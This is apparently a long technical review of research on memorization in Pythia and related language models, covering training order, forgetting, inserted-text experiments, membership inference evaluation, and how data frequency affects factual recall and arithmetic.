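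4. The counts for the 12B model fit a Poisson distribution very well, with and without deduplication.
5. Training order therefore has little effect on memorization.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k events when they occur independently at an average rate of λ:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

The standard 12B model memorized 1.62% of its training sequences, so a batch of 512 should contain about 8.3 memorized sequences on average. At that rate, about 14% of batches would contain exactly 8, 5.5% would contain 12, and one in 4,000 would contain none.

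To check the fit, the team used a quantile-quantile plot, which compares each percentile of the real batches' counts with the same percentile of the Poisson distribution. At a rate of 8.3, for example, the Poisson median is 8 and the 90th percentile is 12. If the percentiles match, the points lie on a diagonal line.

### Why the fit is weak evidence

Sorting the batches by count discards their order, the variable being tested. A trend over training could then show up only indirectly, by making the counts more spread out than in a Poisson distribution. The table compares a constant rate of 8.3 with two steadily rising rates with the same average.

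| Percentile of batches | Constant rate | Rate rises by 50% from start to end | Rate doubles from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 50th | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 90th | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 99th | 16 | 16 | 17 |

A 50% rise leaves all four percentiles unchanged, and a doubling moves three of them by only one sequence. The most extreme batches would differ more, and a formal test on all 286,000 batches could easily detect either trend, but a fit that looks good by eye rules out only large trends. Plotting the counts against the training step would be a much more direct check.

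Duplication is a bigger problem. About 84% of the texts that the deduplicated 12B model memorized are recited, meaning they have at least six copies in the Pile. If a text has exactly six copies and one is in the first batch, the last of the other five will come, on average, 83% of the way through training. For a text with 100 copies, the last one comes about 99% of the way through. The copy in the first batch counts as an early memorized sequence, even though the model trained on the same words again much later. Shuffling spreads the copies evenly over training, so they produce a nearly constant rate of memorized sequences whether or not timing matters.

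A very strong effect of timing on the remaining 16% could go unnoticed. If the model memorized no rare texts from the first steps of training, and the rate for rare texts then rose steadily to twice its average by the end, the overall rate would vary by only about 16% on either side of its average. That is less than in the table's middle column, and the quantile plot would look almost the same.

The deduplicated models' second pass through the data complicates the question further. These models trained on text from about the first 44,000 steps again near the end of training, so an early position does not mean that a text was last used early. The standard models had no second pass, and their counts also fit the Poisson distribution, but the objections about duplication and sorting still apply to them.

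None of this proves that timing matters in Pythia, because the plot would look much the same if it didn't. Answering the question requires experiments that control or measure when a model trains on a text.

### Measuring what remains of a batch

Lesci and colleagues measured the effect of a text's position in training with the difference-in-differences method, which compares the improvement on a trained batch with the improvement on unseen text. Suppose the log-probability of a batch rises by 50 between the last checkpoint before training on it and some later checkpoint, while that of unseen text rises by 42. The estimated effect of training on the batch is then 8. Comparing the two sets only at the later checkpoint would bias the estimate if one set were easier to predict.

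The method assumes that the model would otherwise have improved equally on both sets of text. It also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, which is trivially true when the model sees a text only once.

Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 sequences from each 1,000 steps of training, plus 2,000 validation sequences, and scored them at checkpoints throughout the first pass of the deduplicated models. This let them estimate the effect of the same text at three stages:

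- **Instantaneous memorization** is the effect at the first checkpoint after training on the text.
- **Persistent memorization** is what remains at later checkpoints.
- **Residual memorization** is what remains at the end, which they set at step 95,000 to avoid repeated data.

The instantaneous effect was stronger early in training and declined with the learning rate. By step 95,000, the estimated residual effect was strongest for the last stretches of training and no longer distinguishable from zero for many earlier ones. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both patterns. When it is high, each update changes the weights more, so the model learns more from a text but also overwrites more of what it learned before. Later updates are smaller and do less of both.

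Persistence also grew with model size, and the 70M model retained no measurable effect after the first checkpoint. On average, the remaining effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the text. However, the smaller models had higher learning rates, so size may not explain the whole difference if higher learning rates cause overwriting.

Lesci and colleagues suspect that their results differ from the Poisson result because the two studies used different measures and statistical methods. That seems right, since they measured small average changes in the probability of ordinary text, most of which the model never learns to reproduce exactly. The Poisson analysis counted only exact reproductions, which are mostly of text that appears many times in the training data.

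In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues accept that later work has confirmed the Pythia team's original hypothesis that models memorize later data more. They cite Lesci and colleagues and the data-order test that exposed the mislabelled 2.8B model. That test works because models predict recent text slightly better. These studies support the prediction but don't establish the team's original explanation, that training gradually reworks an internal space. Overwriting at high learning rates would produce the same pattern.

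### Two effects that can cancel out

A later experiment on another model shows how a flat result at the end of training can hide much forgetting. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the second training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The stage has 23,852 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, the same batch size as Pythia. They replaced a small part of the training text with new documents and compared the result with the institute's own run, which otherwise used the same data in the same order.

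The researchers formed pairs of documents of similar type, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. For 4,832 pairs, they had checked that neither document overlapped substantially with the earlier training data, and they inserted the chosen document only once. They measured the effect of training on the inserted document by how much more its probability rose than its partner's.

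At the end of the run, this effect hardly depended on when the document had appeared. It was even slightly larger for later documents. Someone with only the final checkpoint could reasonably have concluded that the model forgot nothing. But the intermediate checkpoints showed two strong trends in opposite directions:

| When the document appeared | Reduction in loss per token at the next checkpoint | Share left at the end | Approximate reduction left |
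|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

Documents seen early in training had a larger initial effect because the learning rate was higher, but much more training followed that could erase it. Averaged over all positions, 68% of the initial effect remained after 1,000–2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000–6,000 and 19% after 12,000–16,000. These figures are upper limits on retention because the effect was first measured an average of 495 steps after the model saw the document.

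The close match in the last column depends on this run's learning rate, which fell linearly to zero. Banaei and colleagues warn that a different schedule would not produce it. Pythia's learning rate followed a curve and fell only to a tenth of its peak, and estimates by Lesci and colleagues suggest that forgetting had the stronger effect there. The example still matters for the Poisson result, because a constant rate of memorization at the end of training would not show that models retain early and late texts equally well.

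### Inserting new texts into Pythia

Huang and colleagues took two copies of a Pythia checkpoint and inserted texts of their choosing into the training data of one. They used 100 passages of 256 tokens from web pages published after the Pile was assembled, and checked that none shared more than a short string with it. They also shuffled the tokens within each passage to get text with no predictable structure.

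Researchers tested whether a model's stage of training affects how easily it memorizes text, using checkpoints from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 of the 160M and 2.8B models. In the main experiment, each passage appeared once every 50,000 sequences. They prompted the 160M model after 40 appearances and the 2.8B model after 20, using pieces of the passage, and recorded the longest stretch each model reproduced exactly.

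Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches, and the 2.8B model memorized more than the 160M model despite half as many exposures. Later checkpoints also did better on the shuffled passages, so the improvement can't come only from predicting normal English better. Shuffled passages were still harder to memorize in nearly every case. The 2.8B model's files are unreliable in other respects, but both copies in each comparison continued training on the same data, so a mismatch with the earlier data should matter little here.

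This appears to contradict the finding that a single exposure has a larger immediate effect early in training, but both can be true. A model at step 80,000 already predicts most of a passage fairly well, so a small improvement may be enough to rank every correct token first. A model at step 1,000 predicts the passage so poorly that even a large improvement may leave many tokens wrong.

The experiment tested the models while they were still encountering the passages, so it shows how readily a checkpoint memorizes but not how long the memory lasts. In a separate test, the memorized stretch was longest 25–100 steps after a single exposure and then shrank. The model therefore seems to be better at memorizing texts exactly when they come late in training, and to have less time to forget them.

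The first advantage may not increase steadily. Biderman and colleagues' position paper describes other research in which models memorized most readily about 10–20% of the way through training. The Pythia experiment used only three checkpoints, so it could have missed a peak between steps 10,000 and 80,000.

### The Hubble models

The most direct evidence about timing comes from models built for the purpose. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained a suite of open models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on filtered web text. The main set has eight models, one for each combination of size, amount of training (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and data version (standard or perturbed). The perturbed version also contains texts that the researchers inserted.

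The inserted texts represent three kinds of risk. The copyright texts are passages from books and Wikipedia, and sentences for which the researchers kept a paraphrase out of the data. The privacy texts are invented biographies, court records and chat logs. The benchmark contamination texts are questions from standard tests with their answers.

For most types of text, the researchers randomly assigned each example to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The examples that appeared 0 times serve as controls and also make the suite useful for testing ways to detect training data. The researchers removed 7,540 documents that already contained the inserted material, and they placed each insertion between two existing documents so that none was split. The inserted copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one.

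This design solves the duplication problem that affects studies of the Pile. If a model reproduces a passage that appeared 16 times, the researchers know the number of copies and know that a random draw determined it, not the passage's own qualities. Wei and colleagues also used the same training software as Pythia, the same number of tokens per step, and a learning rate that likewise followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak.

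#### Dilution

In nearly all the tests, the same texts, inserted the same number of times, left weaker traces in the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution and recommend adding more training data to reduce memorization.

Dilution may largely be an effect of timing. A text with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 steps in the shorter run and about once every 15,000 steps in the longer run, which left the model far more time to forget it between exposures. The final copy would also typically have come further from the end of training.

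The advice assumes that the additional data contains no further copies of the sensitive text. That was true in the experiment, but a developer who collects five times as much web text may also collect more copies of the same news article or leaked address. Each copy would then make up a smaller share of training, but the text's total share would not fall.

At the same number of copies, the 8B models also memorized more than the 1B models. Both sizes had the same peak learning rate, so this comparison avoids a weakness of the Pythia models. The number of copies at which memorization seems to begin depends on the test. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned a clearly higher probability than the standard model did to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times, but exact reproduction became detectable only for passages that appeared 16 times.

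#### Six runs with different timing

To isolate the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens each. Two received all the inserted texts in either the first or the second half of training, and the other four received them in a single quarter. Each text appeared the same number of times in every run.

The model that received the texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. The model that received them in the last quarter had memorized more than the ordinary perturbed model, in which the copies were spread over the whole run, even though the learning rate in that quarter was at most about a quarter of its peak. For repeated texts, having less time to forget evidently mattered more than the smaller updates.

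The single-quarter runs also differ from the ordinary perturbed model in how closely the copies are spaced. A text with 256 copies appeared about every 190 steps in that model but about every 47 steps in the single-quarter runs. The closer spacing could account for some of the extra memorization. Comparing the four single-quarter runs with one another avoids this problem, since the spacing is the same in all of them.

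Wei and colleagues used checkpoints from every 2,000 steps to track memorization of the Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences that appeared 256 times. In all four single-quarter runs, memorization increased while the copies kept appearing, peaked when they stopped, and then declined. The first-quarter run had about 36,000 steps left in which forgetting could occur.

Even 256 copies therefore did not make these memories permanent in a 1B model. This fits Eichin and colleagues' finding that training on other text tends to undo what Pythia models have learned about heavily duplicated texts. *Fresh in memory* (2025) offers weaker support from models fine-tuned on several datasets in turn. A direction in the models' internal activity separated recently used data from data they had never seen. After the fourth stage, this direction did not separate first-stage data from unseen data. Using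 a dataset again suggested that the direction reflected the latest exposure rather than the first. However, the direction survived later training on mixed data, so recency alone cannot explain it.

### Putting sensitive texts first

Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training. Biderman and colleagues had advised in 2023 that moving such data to the start or end would not reduce memorization. The two results are compatible because Biderman and colleagues studied where memorized sequences fell in Pythia's shuffled data, where most of them had other copies elsewhere. In Hubble's timing runs, Wei and colleagues moved every copy at once.

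The Hubble advice therefore works only if a developer can find every copy of a text. A licence or news article that appears early in training does not stay forgotten if the same words return every few thousand steps. Models can also learn the information from reworded copies. Wei and colleagues trained an 8B model on differently worded versions of the biographies. Given most of a biography, it chose the correct missing detail with 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. A developer who moved only exact matches to the start of training could leave much of the information in later data.

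Early placement is less certain to work in a large model. All six timing runs used 1B models. Lesci and colleagues found that larger Pythia models retained more, and Eichin and colleagues found that other training text and weight decay tended less to erase memorized texts in larger models. A model a hundred times as large might therefore retain a text that a 1B model forgets within 36,000 steps.

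Rare memorized texts may also be harder to erase than duplicated ones, as Eichin and colleagues' simulated updates suggested. If that holds in real training runs, placing texts early would do least to make a model forget the few rare ones it memorizes. However, many of those texts may be easy to guess or have close variants elsewhere in the training data, in which case the model has little specific memory to lose. A useful test would be to insert unusual private texts a few times early in the training of an 8B model and track how well the model remembers them through the end of training.

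Biderman and colleagues suggested putting sensitive texts first so that a developer could notice memorization before paying for the whole run. But a model that reproduces a text soon after training on it may no longer do so by the end, so an early test could lead a developer to abandon a run unnecessarily. Retesting at a few later checkpoints would show whether the model was forgetting the text.

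## Detecting whether a text was in the training data

Experiments on forgetting begin with a record of what the model trained on, but an author who suspects that a company trained a model on her novel has only the novel and the model. Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on classifiers trained through commercial services. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

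Extraction makes a model produce training text. Membership inference starts with a complete candidate text and decides only whether it was in the training data, so it might detect a text that the model could never reproduce.

To evaluate a detection method, researchers need texts that the model trained on (members) and comparable texts that it didn't (non-members). Few developers publish either. Pythia's training dataset, the Pile, is public and comes with randomly chosen validation and test portions. Pythia's developers confirmed to Lesci and colleagues that they had not trained on the validation portion. *MoPe* (2023), which introduced an early detection method for language models, called Pythia the "prime candidate" for such studies.

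### How the basic attacks work

Researchers call these methods attacks. Each one computes a score for a text and predicts "member" if the score is below some threshold. Three are especially common:

- **Loss.** The score is the model's average loss on the text. Training on a text lowers its loss, but simple or formulaic text has a low loss anyway.
- **Reference model.** The attacker also measures the loss under a second model and subtracts it, which removes much of the effect of the text's difficulty. The ideal reference is the same model trained without the text, but, as Banaei and colleagues point out, no real attacker has that.
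- **Lowest-probability tokens.** *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this attack under the name Min-K% Prob. It averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, often the bottom 20%, because an unseen text is more likely to contain a few tokens that the model finds very improbable. In a ten-token text, the score depends on two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is 4.26. If training has raised them to 0.04 and 0.05, it is 3.11.

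An invented example shows why a reference model can help:

| Text | In the training data? | Loss | Reference model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News story | Yes | 2.6 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Chemistry abstract | Yes | 3.4 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Recipe | No | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Poem | No | 3.6 | 3.4 | +0.2 |

With a threshold of 3.0, the loss attack flags the news story and the recipe, only one of which was in the training data. Because the results depend on the threshold, researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a random member has a lower score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here, the member has the lower loss in two of the four possible pairs, so the loss attack has an AUC of 0.5. The member has the lower difference in all four pairs, so the reference attack has an AUC of 1.

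### Near-chance results on Pythia

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on the deduplicated Pythia models. They took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven sources in the Pile, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and 10,000 of each from the Pile as a whole. They cut each text to at most 200 words and dropped non-members that largely repeated training text. The table gives AUCs for the whole Pile.

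| Model | Loss | Reference model | Lowest-probability tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.503 | 0.511 | 0.508 |
| 160M | 0.502 | 0.511 | 0.506 |
| 1.4B | 0.504 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| 2.8B | 0.507 | 0.530 | 0.512 |
| 6.9B | 0.510 | 0.549 | 0.516 |
| 12B | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.521 |

The other two attacks, one comparing a text's loss with its compressed size and the other comparing it with the loss on slightly altered copies, never exceeded 0.515. With 10,000 texts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.004, so the 12B model's results are probably a little better than chance. They would still be almost useless for deciding whether a single text was in the training data.

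GitHub was the exception, with AUCs of up to 0.72. Duan and colleagues doubt that code is easier to attack, because so much code repeats that their filter left mainly unusual files as non-members. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, support this explanation. They trained a classifier to separate the same members and non-members by their words alone, without a language model, and it reached an AUC of 0.68.

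### Attacks that detected dates and topics

Other studies had reported AUCs of 0.7 to 0.9, often because their members and non-members came from different periods. The best-known test set, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. An attack can do well on it by recognizing newer topics.

Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect on Pythia. When they replaced the held-out Wikipedia articles with ones created from August 2023 onward, the reference attack's AUC on the 12B model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. At a threshold where the attack wrongly flagged 10% of the newer articles as training data, it wrongly flagged 34% of the original held-out articles, so it was largely separating old articles from new ones.

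Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that "blind" attacks, which never query a model, could beat the best published results on eight test sets. On WikiMIA, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, the best published attack caught 43% of members. Checking whether the latest date in a passage was before 2023 caught 52%, and a classifier based on word counts caught 95%.

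Members and non-members can still be easy to tell apart when their dates are close. Das and colleagues found that physics, mathematics and computing papers posted to one site in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to one conference. In a 2023 study, Meeus and colleagues matched members and non-members from Project Gutenberg, an online library, by the books' original publication dates. In 2024, they found that a word classifier could still separate the two groups almost perfectly, because the library's standard notices had changed. On texts drawn directly from the Pile's random split, the classifier performed close to chance, as expected.

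They also tested five newer attacks on Pythia 6.9B, using Duan and colleagues' data without GitHub, and none did significantly better than chance. Researchers still use flawed tests. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, evaluates a new attack on Pythia with WikiMIA as well as with Duan and colleagues' data. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) uses each text's words to estimate how likely it is to be a member, and can then adjust for differences between members and non-members. But adjustment can do little when dates separate the two groups almost completely.

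Pythia's checkpoints allow a cleaner comparison. Because EleutherAI shuffled the data, texts used just before a checkpoint should be similar to those used just after it, but the model at that checkpoint has trained on only the earlier ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this design at step 97,000 of the deduplicated models. Six attacks on five model sizes from 70M to 2.8B had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013.

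This null result is weaker evidence than it appears. The deduplicated models began to repeat their text between steps 95,600 and 98,700. If the repetition began at step 95,600, the models had already seen the supposed non-members, and no attack could have done much better than chance. The labels are also unreliable for the 2.8B model, which probably trained on the standard Pile in a different order. Wang and colleagues also did not test a reference-model attack, the most successful kind in the 2024 study. Repeating the test at step 90,000 without the 2.8B model would avoid the first two problems.

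### Why a single exposure is hard to detect

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results. One is that the models pass only about once over a very large body of text, so each document has little effect on them. They tested Pythia checkpoints on training text from the preceding 100 steps. The attacks worked best a few thousand steps into training and then gradually got worse. Only the 2.8B model stayed near chance throughout, as one would expect if it never trained on those texts at those steps. In another family of models, each trained on a total of 55 billion tokens, success rose roughly in line with the number of passes over the data.

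The other explanation is that held-out texts overlap with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also appear somewhere in the training data, and for GitHub the figure is 76.9%. The model can therefore have trained on much of the wording of a held-out text. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the best AUC for biomedical papers on the 12B model rose from 0.559 to 0.792.

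That rise is poor evidence for the explanation, because the filter also selects unusual papers. Meeus and colleagues' word classifier scored 0.783 on the filtered set without using a language model. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter makes the two groups differ and advise against using it to build test sets.

Hubble's randomly inserted texts give a better test. In Wei and colleagues' setup, members are texts inserted at least once, and non-members are texts randomly assigned zero copies. The table gives the loss attack's AUC on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens.

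| Copies in training | Passages from little-known books | Invented biographies | Benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A refined version of the lowest-probability attack did better at low counts, but its best result for a single copy was only 0.58. Wei and colleagues had removed documents that matched the inserted texts, and book passages share little wording, so overlap can't explain much of the difficulty there. The main problem seems to be the weak trace left by one exposure, since even the simplest attack works almost perfectly when texts are repeated.

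### Stronger attacks

All of these attacks are cheap, so their failure might reflect poor methods. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a much more expensive one, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA):

1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts.
2. For each text, collect the losses of the models that trained on it and of those that did not.
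3. Measure the target model's loss on the text and work out which of the two groups it fits better.

They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models in total, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models per attack. The target models made one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter. LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in this single-pass setting. It was 0.699 for the 85M model and 0.553 for the largest, with no steady trend in between. Repetition again made the attack more effective. The AUC was 0.744 for a 44M model that trained twice on half the data, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it.

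Predictions for individual texts were unstable. For many members, the chance of a correct answer was close to 50%, so a different random seed could reverse the result. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also concludes that earlier work overstated the attack's effectiveness. In models that generalize well, the attack's precision falls substantially when only a small share of the candidates are members, though its scores remain useful for ranking texts by risk.

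Running LiRA on Pythia would take a lot of compute. At EleutherAI's original speed, training 128 reference copies of the 160M model would take about 132,000 GPU-hours, almost as much as training all eight main models once. Training 128 copies of the 12B model would take over 9 million GPU-hours.

Pooling many texts also strengthens the signal and takes less compute. An attack with an AUC of 0.51 is useless for one text, but with about 15,000 members and as many non-members, its AUC would be three standard errors above chance. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines several attacks over collections of text and correctly identified the training portion of every Pile subset it tested on Pythia. The method worked better on larger models.

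The data-order test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* also combines weak signals. Applied to more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, it detected the original model's training order in most of them. In all but six cases, the probability of such a match arising by chance was at most about 10⁻⁸. Training text therefore leaves traces in Pythia models even where attacks on single documents fail.

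### What a failed attack means for privacy

A failed attack shows that one method, with one kind of access, could not reliably identify typical texts. That is mildly reassuring for someone whose text appeared once in a large training set. But a better attack might still succeed, and the result is weak evidence about the texts most at risk, because the AUC is an average over all the texts tested.

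The standard 12B model can reproduce the tested part of about 1.6% of its training sequences word for word. An attack that identified all of those sequences perfectly and guessed on the rest would have an AUC of 0.016 × 1 + 0.984 × 0.5, or about 0.508. A model can therefore reproduce millions of passages even when an attack's AUC is near chance. For this reason, many studies also report the share of members correctly identified at a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of non-members.

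Successful membership inference doesn't imply that anyone can extract the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in a 140M-parameter model's training data, and 713 were. Even the easiest of these to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

The attacks also test for particular wording, but a privacy breach may depend on the facts in a text. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase Wikipedia passages from the training data while keeping their details. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members, the loss attack flagged only 0.2% of the paraphrases. An auditor who tested a reworded medical record could easily get a negative result even if the model had trained on the original.

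Positive results are hard to use as proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that a copyright owner would have to show that the attack rarely gives a positive result for models that did not train on the work. That requires comparable models trained without it, which the owner can't produce without knowing the rest of the training data and paying for the runs. They consider it sounder evidence to extract the text from the model, or to detect watermarks or random strings that the owner added before publication. If a writer picks one of 1,000 random strings to include in a book, a model that did not train on the book has a one in 1,000 chance of giving that string a higher probability than the other 999.

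## How the training text shapes factual recall and gender bias

A single document usually affects a model too little for membership inference to detect. Facts and wording that recur throughout the training text have much larger effects. Researchers have used Pythia to study how this repetition affects which questions a model answers correctly and how much gender bias it shows.

In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues looked for correlations between the training text and the models' answers in arithmetic and trivia. For gender bias, they retrained models on altered text, which gives stronger evidence about causes but tests only one change.

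### Common numbers and common facts

The arithmetic study adapts a method that Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, then had EleutherAI's GPT-J model multiply it by the numbers from 1 to 50. To summarize the results, they used a performance gap:

gap = (accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers) − (accuracy on the least frequent 10%)

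With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J solved 35.9% of the multiplication problems, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points. Its accuracy was over 20 points higher when the first number was 24 than when it was 23. A model with a general method for multiplying should do about equally well on both, especially since even the "rare" numbers appear millions of times in the Pile.

Biderman and colleagues repeated the test at several checkpoints of the deduplicated Pythia models, multiplying each number from 0 to 99 by each number from 1 to 50. At each checkpoint, they counted how often the first number had appeared in the training text so far. Because the text is shuffled, every count should grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and the ranking of the numbers should hardly change. If the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers widens, the cause must therefore be a change in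 the model rather than a change in which numbers are common.

The table gives the gap in percentage points, with 4 or 16 worked examples in the prompt.

| Step | 1B, 4 examples | 2.8B, 4 examples | 2.8B, 16 examples | 12B, 4 examples | 12B, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 11.6 |
| 39,000 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| 65,000 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 24.8 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
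| 91,000 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 58.0 | 54.2 |
| 117,000 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 72.4 | 63.4 |
| 143,000 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 75.6 | 62.4 |

A final gap of 75.6 points means the 12B model solved at least 75.6% of the problems with the most common numbers and at most 24.4% of those with the rarest.

Models below about 1 billion parameters got most arithmetic problems wrong whatever the numbers, which left little room for a gap. The 1B model's small gap therefore doesn't show that frequency matters less in small models. A model that solved every problem would have no gap either. GPT-J, for example, solved 88.2% of addition problems with two worked examples, and its gap was only 16.8 points. The gap is largest when a model has partly learned a task, so its growth in the larger Pythia models may simply mean that they learn to multiply common numbers first. Biderman and colleagues call the correlation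 an emergent property of larger models, but the smaller models' low accuracy could explain much of the difference between sizes.

To study factual recall, the Pythia researchers used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and a counting method from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). For a question about where the poet Dante was born, software identifies the main entity in the question (Dante) and in the answer (Florence), then counts the documents that mention both. The Pythia researchers instead counted the training sequences up to each checkpoint that contained both entities. They gave the model four worked examples and accepted only answers that exactly matched one on TriviaQA's list.

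Accuracy rose with the count and improved over training mainly in the larger models. Biderman and colleagues published these results only as graphs, so the multiplication figures are more precise.

Both counts are rough measures of how often a model has seen a fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The Pythia counts may be even noisier, because one training sequence can include parts of several unrelated documents.

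### The claimed phase change after step 65,000

*Pythia* reports a "significant phase change" after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, when models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show a correlation between accuracy and frequency.

The multiplication results contradict this. With four worked examples, the gap grew from 12.6 to 33.6 points in the 2.8B model and from 13.2 to 29.0 in the 12B model between steps 13,000 and 39,000. By step 65,000, the 12B model's gap had already reached 62% of its final size. It grew by 15.8, 18.0, 11.0, 14.4 and 3.2 points between successive tested checkpoints, which looks like fairly steady growth that slows near the end.

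The 2.8B model with 16 examples comes closest to showing a late jump. Its gap fell to 24.8 points at step 65,000 and then rose to 47.0. But each gap compares only ten common numbers with ten rare ones, so some of that movement could be noise. The tested checkpoints are also 26,000 steps apart, too far to distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one. EleutherAI saved 25 other checkpoints in each interval, so anyone could run a finer test without training a model.

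The 12B model is more reliable here because the 2.8B deduplicated model was probably trained on the standard Pile instead of the deduplicated version. This mix-up should have little effect on the ranking of two-digit numbers, but it could distort the counts for rare trivia entities.

The claim may have been based on the graphs for addition or trivia. For facts, though, later work on another model also suggests an early start. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studied six checkpoints of an OLMo model, beginning at step 5,000. How often a fact appeared in the training text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it, and the model had learned many of the common facts early in training.

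### Whether frequency is the cause

Round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are common in ordinary text and also easy to multiply. When Razeghi and colleagues had GPT-J convert decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, it was nearly perfect with eight worked examples, and there was hardly any accuracy gap between common and rare numbers. Part of the gap in multiplication could therefore come from the difficulty of the problems. Comparing common and rare numbers of similar difficulty, or retraining on text with some numbers replaced, would help separate the effects of frequency and difficulty, but Biderman and colleagues did neither.

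The causal evidence is stronger for facts. Kandpal and colleagues sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each of several frequency bands and deleted every document relevant to those questions from C4, a large collection of web text. They then trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another on the remaining documents.

The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions with few relevant documents, so the deletion made little difference there. The deletion removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. Since this made it only slightly worse overall, the shorter training probably can't explain the large drops.

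Models evidently learn these facts from documents that mention both entities. But the experiment only compared training on all of the relevant documents with training on none, so it doesn't show how much better a model would learn a fact if the number of such documents rose from 100 to 1,000.

Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether questions about rare facts are just harder. On another set of questions, people who could read the relevant Wikipedia article did best on the rare facts, the opposite of the models' pattern. General difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain the models' results, although reading an answer in an article is a different task from recalling it.

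Two later studies suggest that a simple count leaves out a lot. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question with different names for the same person or thing. In 23.7% of pairs in a preliminary test of Pythia 12B, changing only the name changed whether the answer was correct. For example, the model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

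Across the models with public training text, accuracy was related both to how often the particular name appeared in that text and to how often the entity appeared under any name. Predictions based on a count that combines all the names will therefore tend to overestimate how well a model can answer a question that uses a rare name.

*LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model learned and forgot over intervals of 20,000 steps. How often a fact appeared in an interval did not fully determine whether the model learned or forgot it. The model learned the highest percentage of facts in the last interval, so when a fact appears may also matter.

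Biderman and colleagues suggest that developers could count how often a fact appears in the training text to estimate whether a model of a given size will recall it. That seems reasonable for predicting average accuracy over many facts, but the estimate would be poor for a single fact.

### Replacing masculine pronouns late in training

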